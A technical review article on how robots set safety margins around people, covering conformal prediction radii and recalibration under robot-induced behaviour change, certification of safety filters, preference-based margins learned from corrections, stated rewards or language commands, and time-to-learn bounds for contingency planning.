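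However, the 80% is an average over all shoppers. If eight in ten stroll and two in ten rush about, the radius may cover everyone who strolls and nobody who rushes. It is also an average over the sets of nine walks that the designer might have recorded. With only nine walks, there is a 7% chance of getting a radius that covers less than 60% of shoppers. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guard against an unlucky sample by choosing a higher rank. For a miss rate of 10%, the basic rule takes the 901st of 1,000 scores. They take the 939th, which makes them 95% confident that the radius is large enough to keep the miss rate within 10%.

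Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, credit Lars Lindemann and colleagues with bringing such regions into robot planning in 2023. Their robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and the plan has to avoid every position within the radius of each forecast. For collisions, this means

distance(x_R(t), ŷ_t) ≥ d + r at every step t

where d is the distance at which the two would touch. The planner hardly changes, since it only has to keep a larger distance from the predicted path. If it finds such a plan, the robot avoids a collision with probability at least 1 − α.

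### When new walks do not resemble the old

The rank argument requires the new walk and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent walks from one unchanging population meet this requirement, but successive steps of the same walk don't, because a shopper's position depends on where she was a moment ago. This is another reason to give each walk a single score.

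Exchangeability fails if the designer records walks on a quiet Tuesday and the robot then works on a busy Saturday. Rahaman and colleagues deal with such changes when the robot can observe something that drives them, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial walks for any given density, then calibrate on walks generated for the density the robot currently sees. They also enlarge the radius to allow for a chosen amount of difference between artificial and real walks. In their simulations, the method of Lindemann and colleagues led to more safety violations than theirs when conditions changed.

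The robot can also cause the change itself. Suppose it passes shoppers at 2 metres while the designer collects data. They hardly react, so the calibrated radius is 0.3 metres. With that radius, the robot passes 0.8 metres from each predicted path, and shoppers swerve by 0.7 metres, far outside the radius. If the designer recalibrates on the new data, the radius becomes 0.7 metres and the robot passes at 1.2 metres. Shoppers then swerve less, so the new radius is wrong too, because it was again calibrated on how people behaved before the robot changed its distance.

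Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They published one answer in November 2025, and Binny and Dixit (2025) published another that month in *Who Moved My Distribution?*

### Limiting how much people can change between updates

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method, the robot works in episodes. During episode j, it repeats the same plan in many encounters, and the designer computes the radius q_j that fits people's behaviour around that plan. The next plan will make people move differently, but the method assumes a limit on how differently. If none of the robot's control inputs changes by more than Δu, nobody's position changes by more than L·Δu. The next radius therefore has to satisfy

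r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + L·Δu

This is circular, because Δu depends on the next plan, which depends on r_{j+1}. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by assuming that a small change in the radius also changes the plan only a little. They combine the two effects in one number, κ, which bounds how far people's positions can shift for each metre of change in the radius:

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ |r_{j+1} − r_j|

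If the measured q_j is smaller than the current radius, the smallest solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, the radius calculated from the data is only 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. The formula gives 1.2 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres over the calculated radius. Reducing the radius from 2 to 1.2 metres can shift people by at most 0.2 metres, so the margin is enough.

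The designer has to start from a radius known to be safe, and the planner has to find a plan in every episode. Under these conditions, each episode keeps the chosen safety level, with high confidence, and the formula works for any κ below 1. Convergence requires more. Apart from sampling error, the distance to the final radius is multiplied in each episode by at most

2κ / (1 − κ)

which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3.

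In a simulated test, a car drove past a pedestrian who moved away as it approached, a reaction the forecast deliberately ignored. With 1,000 encounters per episode and a target of 90%, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and at least 90% of the pedestrian's paths stayed inside it. Recalibrating without the extra term initially left almost none of the paths inside the radius, probably because the car was far away when the data were collected and then came much closer. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and also left nearly every path outside. Paths outside the radius do not necessarily mean collisions, because this pedestrian left it largely by getting out of the car's way.

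In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. But κ was 0.6, outside the range in which the theorem guarantees convergence. The radius may have converged anyway because it was shrinking, a case for which the proof gives a smaller factor, 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 here. The test also provides little evidence of the extra term's value, because no version of the method had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little between updates.

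The assumption about L is hard to meet in the aisle. If the robot moves a few centimetres to the left, a shopper who was about to pass the display on that side may switch to the other, changing her path by metres. No useful value of L covers that. Even for people who react smoothly, the value of L given by the formula grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating L from data instead, which lowers the confidence in the guarantee.

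### Repeating the calibration until it settles

Binny and Dixit add no term for the next change in behaviour. They run the robot with its current radius, collect new encounters, recalibrate, and repeat until the radius stops changing. To avoid large jumps, they move only part of the way each time:

new radius = (1 − γ) · old radius + γ · measured radius

The process converges if

L_MPC · L_CP < 1

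L_MPC measures how strongly a change in the radius affects the encounters, and L_CP measures how strongly a change in the encounters affects the measured radius. If their product is below 1, the changes shrink each round and the radius approaches a value that fits the behaviour it causes. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions, so convergence depends mainly on how sharply people react to the robot.

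The experiments tested the method on simulated vehicles that plan around each other. A "miss" in the table is a forecast whose radius did not contain the other vehicle's actual position. With two vehicles, only one used the calibrated radius, and the accepted miss rate was 15%. With three, all of them used it, and the accepted rate was 10%. A run counts as a success if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and there are no collisions.

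| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Misses | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two | Once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three | Once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, predictor retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

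A single calibration made the radius far too large with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and far too small with three. A designer therefore can't correct for interaction by always adding or always removing clearance.

Repeating the calibration brought the miss rate close to its target in both cases. With three vehicles, however, the radius settled only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the predictor. Without retraining, it met their stopping rule after four rounds but began to swing again when they continued the process, which suggests that the condition for convergence did not hold.

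The guarantee also applies only once the process has converged. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the collision rate was 0% after the first calibration, 6.5% after the second and 0.5% after the fourth. Data collection starts with a robot that has no extra clearance and collides in more than 40% of runs, so the early rounds have to run in simulation. The robot used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues starts with a wide radius and could in principle learn among real people, but it would need hundreds of encounters for every update.

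### A buffer that adapts during the encounter

An error of half a metre matters little if the shopper is walking away from the robot and a great deal if she is coming towards it. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, therefore measure how far an error affects the condition that their safety filter checks. The filter is a control barrier function with h equal to the squared distance between robot and person minus 1, in metres. Leaving aside a small correction for working in discrete time, it requires

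B = (rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0

so the robot has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. B depends on what the person is doing, which the robot has to predict. The filter therefore computes a predicted value B̂ and requires it to be at least λ, a buffer against prediction errors.

Conformal risk control chooses λ by limiting the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of misses. The loss here is the amount by which the error exceeds the buffer:

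loss(λ) = max{ 0, |B − B̂| − λ }

Gonzales and colleagues choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss on simulated encounters, plus a small correction, below a limit *a*. They give later moments of an encounter more weight because successive moments aren't exchangeable.

A limit on the average loss also limits how often large losses can occur. By Markov's inequality, a loss with an average of at most a exceeds ε with probability at most a/ε. To keep the probability of failure at p, the filter therefore needs a second buffer on top of λ:

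ε = (a + D) / p

D allows for the remaining lack of exchangeability. With a = 0.01 and p = 0.01, ε is at least 1. If the robot and the person are both standing still, they must then be at least 1.41 metres apart instead of 1, even when λ is close to zero. Gonzales and colleagues write that D is hard to compute and probably small, but dividing by p multiplies it by 100. The guarantee also covers only a single step of 0.1 seconds. Over an 8-second encounter, a 1% risk per step would compound to 55% if the steps were independent.

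Gonzales and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the right λ from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them, B̂ and the time. The filter can then require more room when the person is hard to predict and less when she isn't, whereas a fixed λ would have to suit the most uncertain moments of an encounter.

In 100 simulated head-on encounters, a person passed the robot on the left or the right at random. Without a buffer, the robot always reached its goal but collided in 16% of runs. With a fixed λ, it never collided but reached its goal in only 14% of runs. The adaptive version collided in 2% and reached its goal in 78%. In simulated crowds, the adaptive version reduced collisions from 38.8% to 3.0%.

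These are large improvements, but the robot missed its target of 99% safety. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that predicts λ. They also expect the method to do worse if people behave differently from those in the calibration data. Such a difference is likely near a real robot, because the crowd model is based on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present.

### Certifying a finished filter

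Designers can also use observed behaviour to test a filter they have already built. Hu does this for the belief-space filter, which guards only against the types of person the robot still considers likely. The proof that this filter is safe assumes that the value function is exact and that the inference hypothesis holds, but a real system may meet neither condition. Hu therefore adapts a method by Lin and Bansal that measures how often the whole system fails. The adapted method starts simulations at random states inside the learned safe set, runs each for ten seconds against a trained adversary, and counts the failures.

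If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing k failures or fewer in N runs is

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{N−i}

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Hu finds the p at which this probability falls to 1 in 100,000. If the filter really failed more often than that, so few failures would be extremely unlikely. With no failures in 20,000 runs, the sum is just (1 − p)^20,000, and the bound on p is about 0.06%.

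The filter failed in 438 of the 20,000 runs, or 2.19%. The upper bound on its failure rate is 2.66%, so Hu certifies a safety level of 97.34%. The bound is about half a percentage point above the observed rate because it must hold with high confidence.

Most of these failures happened after the person had acted outside the inferred bound. Using the filter only in states with a value V of at least 0.7, instead of 0.1, raises the certified level to 98.7%, but it also excludes states where the robot's inference works well. Hu instead excludes states where the inference is likely to fail. He trains a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict, from the starting state, whether the person will stay inside the inferred bound throughout. The states that pass this test and have a high enough V form the trusted inference region.

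In 20,000 new runs that started in this region, the filter failed 107 times, which certifies a safety rate of 99.21%. The classifier seems to have removed other failures as well as failures of inference. Failures in which the person stayed inside the bound fell from 100 in the first set of runs to 6 in the second. States in which the inference is likely to fail may also be difficult for the filter in other ways.

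In exchange, the robot can't use the filter in encounters that start in a state the classifier rejects. The classifier rejected 4.67% of states in a separate test. In those encounters, the robot has to hand over control, for example to a human driver, or switch to a more cautious filter, and the certificate doesn't cover what happens then. If the robot had no protection in them, it would be certified safe in only about 94.6% of all encounters, fewer than without the classifier. The higher figure is therefore an improvement only if the fallback works. However, Hu shows that reaching the same certified level by raising the threshold on V would reject many more states.

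The guarantee also holds only for the adversary used in the simulations. Hu acknowledges this and expects the filter to fail less often against less aggressive people. That is plausible, but a trained adversary need not be the hardest opponent, as Hu and colleagues' earlier trials suggest. A shopper who isn't trying to cause a collision may also do things the adversary never did. Hu also assumes that the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters. The simulated adversary already reacted to the filter during the 20,000 runs, so the larger worry is that real people would react differently.

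Even 99.21% is low for daily use. A robot that met 500 shoppers a day could fail with about four of them and still meet that standard. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with Hu's level of confidence would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected test driving as a proof of safety because of numbers like this. A simulator can produce that many runs, but the result depends on how closely its simulated people resemble real shoppers.

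## Margins set by what the person wants from the robot

A robot could pass every shopper at arm's length without touching anyone, and some shoppers would still want it farther away. Researchers who set margins by the person's wishes treat the margin from collision analysis as a minimum. People differ both in how close they will let a robot come and in what they want it to avoid. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, give examples that would not appear on a floor plan, such as an expensive rug or the corner of a living room where somebody is working out. The robot's sensors register the rug as free floor, so the robot has to learn from the owner to avoid it.

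Reward weights θ can also express what a person wants from the robot, but here the reward θᵀφ(ξ) scores the robot's own path ξ. The features φ(ξ) might be the length of the path and the number of seconds the robot spends within 1.2 metres of a shopper. The robot is unsure of θ and can't infer it from how she walks, so she has to correct the robot, or someone has to tell it what she wants.

### Learning from a push

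Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to its user. The arm avoids obstacles, but it doesn't know whether she minds coffee passing over her laptop or across a nearby table. If she dislikes the path, she pushes the arm onto a better one. An earlier method, the Preference Perceptron, compares the two paths and moves its estimate of the weights by a fixed fraction α of the difference:

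θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + α [φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

If the laptop is beside the table, one push from the person moves the cup away from both. The estimate then penalizes bringing the cup near either one, although she may have been happy for it to cross the table. The perceptron keeps only a best guess, so the robot has no record that it has good evidence about the laptop and little about the table.

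Losey and O'Malley replace α with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Alongside the estimate, the robot now keeps a covariance matrix P, which records how unsure it is about each weight:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

new P = (I − KH)(P + M)

N is the noise in her corrections, and M accounts for drift in her preferences. H is how much the features of her ideal path would change if her weights changed. With a single weight, no drift, and H, N and the initial P all equal to 1, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, so each correction moves the estimate less than the last. The variance shrinks along with the gain.

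If the laptop is far from the arm's path, H is close to zero and a correction teaches the robot nothing about the laptop. The robot therefore learns fastest in scenes where its path runs near the things it is unsure about. It can choose such scenes in advance, because the new P doesn't depend on which correction she gives. The scenes can be virtual for coffee and laptops. Learning how much room a person likes is harder, since the robot may have to come close enough for her to push it away.

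Once the corrections stop, the robot plans cautiously with what it has. It takes its estimate and, for each of the k weights, two variants one standard deviation to either side. It then looks for the path with the best worst case over these 2k + 1 weightings:

ξ = argmax over ξ of [ min over θ in the set of θᵀφ(ξ) ]

A robot that is sure about the laptop and unsure about the table will keep the coffee away from the table as well. The nested search for the path with the best worst-case score across weightings is hard for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley reverse its order. They find the best path for each weighting, pick the weighting whose best path scores lowest, and follow that path. This gives up some protection because they don't check how the chosen path would score under the other weightings.

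The experiments tested the learning only on a simulated user with two preferences, in 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting point. At each step, the simulated user corrected only the point on the path that was farthest from its preferred position, which violates the Kalman filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than the perceptron, measured by both the error in the weights and the reward lost. Choosing informative scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and none of the other. The cautious planning appears only in example scenes, so the results support the learning much better than the safety of the robot's later behavior.

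### A stated reward as evidence

Designers often write the weights down themselves. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should treat these weights as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. In their example, a designer expects her robot to meet dirt paths and grass, and she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, which she didn't anticipate, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into lava if it meets some.

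They assume that a designer tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. If θ̃ is what she wrote and θ is what she wants,

P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θᵀφ̃) / Z(θ)

Here φ̃ is the vector of average features of the behaviour that θ̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at choosing weights. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a belief about θ.

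The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes. The true weight on lava then drops out of both the exponential and Z(θ), so reading her reward doesn't change the robot's belief about that weight. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that it is harmless. Similarly, a designer who tuned a shop robot in wide aisles, where it never came within a metre of anyone, has told it nothing about how much a shopper would mind it passing 40 centimetres away.

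Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and whose test maps were 5% lava. A robot that inferred the reward and planned cautiously entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor and saw each cell only as 50 raw numbers. All methods did worse when the designer defined her reward on the output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the planner then couldn't tell the two apart, so it couldn't plan cautiously around the lava.

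People may also find it easier to state what they want for one place at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had participants set weights separately for each environment, then combined the answers by the same kind of inference. One of the two tasks was to plan a robot arm's motion near a person and fragile objects. Compared with setting a single reward for all environments, participants took 51.4% less time and the results lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. However, the robot planned with the average of the inferred weights, so it was not more cautious when those weights were uncertain.

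### Choosing a route under several weightings

Because the reward is linear in the weights θ, the expected reward of a path, E[θᵀφ(ξ)], equals E[θ]ᵀφ(ξ). A robot that maximises expected reward therefore behaves as if the average weights were the true ones, however uncertain it is about them.

Suppose the shop robot can take a 6-metre route that spends 4 seconds within 1.2 metres of the shopper, or a 9-metre detour that never comes that close. It loses one point for each metre travelled and w points for each second within 1.2 metres of her, and it considers three values of w. It can compare the routes by expected reward, worst-case reward, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst share of its belief about w.

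| | Belief | Close route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind (w = 0) | 0.6 | −6 | −9 |
| She minds a little (w = 0.5) | 0.3 | −8 | −9 |
| She minds a lot (w = 2) | 0.1 | −14 | −9 |
| **Expected value** | | −7.4 | −9 |
| **CVaR, worst 50%** | | −8.8 | −9 |
| **CVaR, worst 20%** | | −11 | −9 |
| **Worst case** | | −14 | −9 |

The close route has the better expected value, but the detour has the better worst case. As the share shrinks, CVaR switches from favouring the close route to favouring the detour, here at about 47%. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2020 paper on planning with an unknown reward, balances expected reward against CVaR according to the user's aversion to risk. It reports better overall performance than either a worst-case method or one that ignores risk.

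Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a flaw in worst-case planning, which is that the robot's choice can depend on the reference point used for scoring. In the table's example, suppose the robot scores each route by how much better or worse it is than the close route. The close route then scores 0 under every weighting, and the detour scores −3, −1 and +5. The detour's worst case is now −3, so the "cautious" choice is to pass close to the shopper, even though only the reference point has changed. Choosing by expected value avoids this problem because changing the reference shifts both routes' expected scores by the same amount. A designer who wants caution therefore has to decide what the robot should fall back on when it is unsure. Using the robot's starting position as the reference makes it tend to stay put. In the lava tests, the best reference was the average behaviour from training,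 probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

The same tests compared choosing the worst weighting once for a whole path with choosing it again at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic because the weights can change along the path, but it kept the robot safe much more reliably. The robot has only a limited sample of weightings, and any one of them is unlikely to give every kind of terrain a low value.

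This caution also makes the robot avoid good things it doesn't recognise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) likewise combines hedging over possible rewards with requests for more input when the uncertainty is too great. A shop robot, however, can rarely stop to ask a shopper questions.

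### Mud that nobody demonstrated

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a simulated ground vehicle. A person drove it along asphalt in an area with some grass but no mud, and the vehicle then had to cross areas with mud. The standard maximum-entropy method left mud at its starting weight of 0, higher than the −0.304 it had learned for grass, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass.

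The cautious method keeps a belief over 64 sets of weights and uses normalised entropy to measure how spread out that belief is for each terrain. If the entropy reaches 1 − ε, the terrain gets the lowest weight on the list; otherwise it gets its average weight. The table compares the standard method with two versions of the cautious one, only one of which starts with a belief that favours some terrains. Each entry is an average over five runs.

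| | Standard | No initial preference | With initial preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in mud, test 1 | 31.2% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| Time in mud, test 2 | 17.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Time in mud, test 3 | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, test 1 | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| Path length, test 2 | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| Path length, test 3 | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The vehicle usually avoided mud without driving much farther, though in the second test its route was more than 60% longer. But the cautious rule never applied, because with ε = 0.01 the threshold was 0.99 and the highest entropy for any terrain was 0.981. Mud therefore got its average weight. The allowed weights ran from −2 to 1, and a belief spread evenly over them averages −0.5, so much of the success probably came from allowing more negative weights than positive ones. At ε = 0.05, as Ellis and colleagues note, the rule does apply in the version without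 an initial preference, and it gives both mud and grass −2. The vehicle would then have no reason to choose grass over mud.

### Instructions in words and pictures

More recent methods let the user name a restriction directly. In Santos and colleagues' system, a person says something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which matches words to parts of an image, finds the area in the camera picture, and the system adds it to the failure set:

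new F = old F ∪ (the area the person described)

The robot then updates its value function V and the safety filter that depends on it. It starts from the old V because a new restriction usually changes only nearby values.

In two simulated homes and one test on a real wheeled robot, this filter respected both the walls and the person's restriction, while an ordinary planner that received the same restriction as a heavy penalty did not. In the home gym, the planner with the penalty collided, and in the hallway it slowed down and then drove over the rug. The real robot took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal with the filter, compared with 17.6 seconds with a planner that ignored the caution tape.

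The timing and wording of the command both affected the result. The filter needed 3 seconds to update, and when the command came late, the robot could only leave the forbidden area as fast as possible. The filter also enforces a wrongly marked area as strictly as a wall, and the size of the error depended on the wording. When the person asked the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", it marked an area 0.83 times the true size. For "exercise station", the marked area was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room.

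*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that takes the restriction as an input, so a new instruction doesn't require recomputing V. One reason for building it was that general-purpose robot policies can fail to follow safety instructions unlike those in their training. In pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and partially generalized to restrictions it hadn't seen in training. With *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. In a test that replayed 30 recorded sweeps toward such regions, the filter kept the objects beyond the required distance.

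A user who can't describe what bothers her can still show what she considers unsafe by stopping the robot. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system built from runs that a user stopped when they became unsafe. The user chooses what share of future errors the system must flag, and conformal prediction guarantees that it will flag that share. The guarantee applies to what she herself considered unsafe, so a more tolerant user would get a different warning system for the same robot.

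All of these users own, operate or supervise the robot. But a shopper has usually said nothing to it and has no button to press, so the robot has to start with a guess about what people in general want.

### Limit or penalty

Researchers disagree about whether the clearance a person wants should be a hard constraint, which the robot may never break, or a penalty that it weighs against everything else. In the route example, spending 4 seconds close to someone who minds a little adds a penalty of 2 points, so the robot will crowd her whenever keeping its distance would add more than 2 metres to the trip. If she meant that the robot must not come within 1.2 metres, no finite penalty expresses that exactly, because a long enough detour would outweigh it.

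A margin treated as a constraint can instead be too rigid. If a shopper who wants 1.2 metres of clearance stands in the middle of a 2-metre aisle, the robot can't pass, however slowly it moves and however little she would mind this once. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, report that large fixed margins cause detours and timeouts indoors, while small ones lead to risky shortcuts. Their robot learns how much clearance suits the situation and uses it to rank possible paths. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) keeps a safety filter but gives people a larger margin than objects. In one test, a person backs the robot towards a wall until it can't keep its distance from both. The filter is designed to make the robot settle nearer the wall than the person.

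Santos and colleagues' comparison favors constraints but doesn't isolate their effect, because the filter also looked further ahead than the planner and accounted for disturbances that the planner didn't. The planner may have failed because it didn't look far enough ahead to turn in time, rather than because it rated crossing the rug as worthwhile. Santos and colleagues also report only whether each method complied in each scene, not how often it would over many runs.

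Many designers use both. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a walking robot with a strict safety distance of 0.8 metres from any obstacle and a separate reward for comfort:

comfort = exp(−α (d − 1.2)²)

where d is the distance to the person in metres and α sets how sharply comfort falls. The robot can trade comfort for progress, but training gives it no allowance for coming closer than 0.8 metres. The formula also shows how much a designer can assume about people's wishes without asking them. It has the same ideal distance for everyone, and it scores a robot 2 metres away exactly as it scores one 40 centimetres away. Someone who would rather the robot stayed across the room doesn't fit it.

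In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) keep the safety constraints fixed and learn which of the plans that satisfy them the user prefers. In simulations, an online user study and trials with a feeding robot, their method adapted to users more effectively and with fewer interactions than the alternatives. The user's preferences can affect which safe plan the robot chooses, but can't make it accept a plan that the constraints rule out.

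### When the person wants the robot closer

That arrangement works as long as the user wants at least as much room as the collision analysis requires. A person who needs help getting dressed wants the robot to touch her, and a filter that counts every contact as a failure will stop the robot. Santos and colleagues' update can't allow that contact, because it can only add to the failure set. They assume that the robot and the person aren't expected to touch.

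A person who wants the robot close can still move suddenly, for example when she sneezes. If the margin was set to cover such movements, reducing it because she asked may leave it too small.

Li (2025), in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, changes what counts as a failure instead. The robot may either avoid contact or make contact with low impact. In terms of the margin function, with both quantities scaled to the same units, this could be written as

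g(x) = max{ clearance, allowed impact − actual impact }

which is negative only when the robot touches her too hard. The robot can then keep working when it is unsure how she will move, where a ban on all contact might freeze it. In dressing tasks, Li reports that this cut the time by 78% without compromising safety.

Safety then depends on how hard the robot might press, and predicting that requires knowing where the body of the person being dressed is. Clothing hides the elbow during dressing, so Li also built an estimator that encloses it in a box. The box contained the elbow 92% of the time. The person's preferences can determine which touches are welcome and how much clearance the robot keeps, but the impact limit has to come from another source because the force that would injure her elbow doesn't depend on what she prefers.

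## How long the robot must guard against every possible preference

A robot that plans around a shopper's preferences has to decide when it can stop guarding against the ones she probably doesn't have. Suppose it concludes that she will pass a display on the left. Until it had enough evidence for that, it had to guard against every preference she might have, and its conclusion holds only until she changes her mind. Researchers have studied how long the robot takes to learn a preference much more closely than how long the person keeps it.

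### How quickly evidence adds up

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. If each observation is r times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the only alternative, it multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by r. To get from a starting belief p₀ to a required belief p, the robot needs

n = [ ln(p / (1−p)) − ln(p₀ / (1−p₀)) ] / ln r

observations, rounded up. From even odds to 90%, this is ln 9 / ln r. The table also gives the time at ten observations a second, a rate that Bajcsy and colleagues use as an example.

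| Starting belief in the truth | Required belief | r = 1.5 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 6 (0.6 s) | 24 (2.4 s) |
| 10% | 90% | 11 (1.1 s) | 47 (4.7 s) |
| 50% | 99.9% | 18 (1.8 s) | 73 (7.3 s) |

A shopper walking at 1.4 metres a second covers less than a metre in 0.6 seconds and 6.6 metres in 4.7 seconds. If the robot is also driving towards her at 1 metre a second, the longer time requires it to start learning when she is 11 metres away, and in many shops it couldn't see her from there.

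The level of belief the robot requires before narrowing its assumption about a shopper's preferences also matters. With a 90% threshold, it can be wrong about one shopper in ten even if its model is exactly right. Raising the threshold to 99.9% triples the wait.

These times are probably too short for a real robot. If a robot takes ten measurements a second of someone who takes two steps a second, it measures each step about five times. Those measurements are partly redundant, so a robot that counts them as separate evidence becomes confident too soon. People also sometimes step the wrong way, so r varies from one observation to the next and is sometimes below 1. A designer who wants a bound on the time-to-learn has to consider everything the person might do.

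### The fastest and slowest a robot can learn

Bajcsy and colleagues compute such bounds by treating the learning algorithm as a dynamical system. The state z combines the person's position with the robot's belief. The input is her action, which moves her and also changes what the robot believes:

z = (x_H, b),  z′ = ( f_H(x_H, u_H), f_L(b, x_H, u_H) )

The function f_H describes how she moves, and f_L updates the robot's belief once, for example by Bayes' rule. We can then use reachable sets, with the robot's belief as one of the coordinates, to determine when the robot will know what she wants. The target is every state in which the robot gives the true hypothesis θ* a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that is confident in a wrong hypothesis therefore hasn't reached the target, though it would count as having learned under the entropy formula that Peters and colleagues use for contingency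 games.

Let l(z) be zero or negative inside the target and positive outside. Starting from V₀ = l, the best case after k observations is

V_k(z) = min{ l(z), min over u_H of V_{k−1}(z′) }

The best-case time-to-learn is the smallest k for which V_k(z) ≤ 0. Here the person picks whichever actions teach the robot fastest. For the worst case, the inner minimum becomes a maximum, and she picks the actions that keep it uncertain for as long as possible. The designer repeats the calculation for each hypothesis and sets the branching time to the longest worst case:

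t_b = max over θ* of TTL(θ*)

where TTL(θ*) is the worst-case time-to-learn when θ* is true.

The worst case needs some limit on the person's actions, or she could abandon her goal and mislead the robot indefinitely. Bajcsy and colleagues let her take only actions with P(u_H | x_H; θ*) ≥ δ, meaning those reasonably likely for someone with goal θ*.

The choice of δ can change the worst-case time a great deal. Suppose a shopper who is going left around the display steps left with probability 0.6, straight ahead with 0.3 and right with 0.1, and the probabilities are mirrored for one who is going right. At δ = 0.35, a shopper going left may only step left. Each left step is six times as likely if she is going left as if she is going right, so two steps are enough for the robot to reach 90% confidence. At δ = 0.27, she may also walk straight ahead, which is equally likely under both hypotheses,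 so in the worst case the robot learns nothing until she reaches the display. At δ = 0.05, she may even step right, and the robot may come to believe in the wrong side. The worst-case time therefore applies only to people who never take an action with probability below δ.

The calculation also shows which movements teach the robot fastest and slowest. In a simulated living room with two possible goals, a person taught it fastest by turning towards her goal early instead of following the most efficient path, and slowest by zigzagging.

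### Branching at an intersection

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the worst-case time on a simulated car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. A human driver came from the opposite direction at 6 metres a second and would either go straight or turn left. The driver had three steering choices, and δ was 0.27. The simulated car received an observation about every 0.09 seconds.

They compared three planners. The first guarded against both manoeuvres for the whole plan. The second was a contingency planner that branched after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by guesswork. The third was the same contingency planner but branched after the worst-case time-to-learn. The table gives averages over several starting speeds and both manoeuvres. A negative distance means the cars overlapped.

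| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the goal | Closest distance between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards throughout | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Favours the truth | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Favours the wrong manoeuvre | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Favours the truth | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
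| Branches at the worst-case time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Favours the wrong manoeuvre | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

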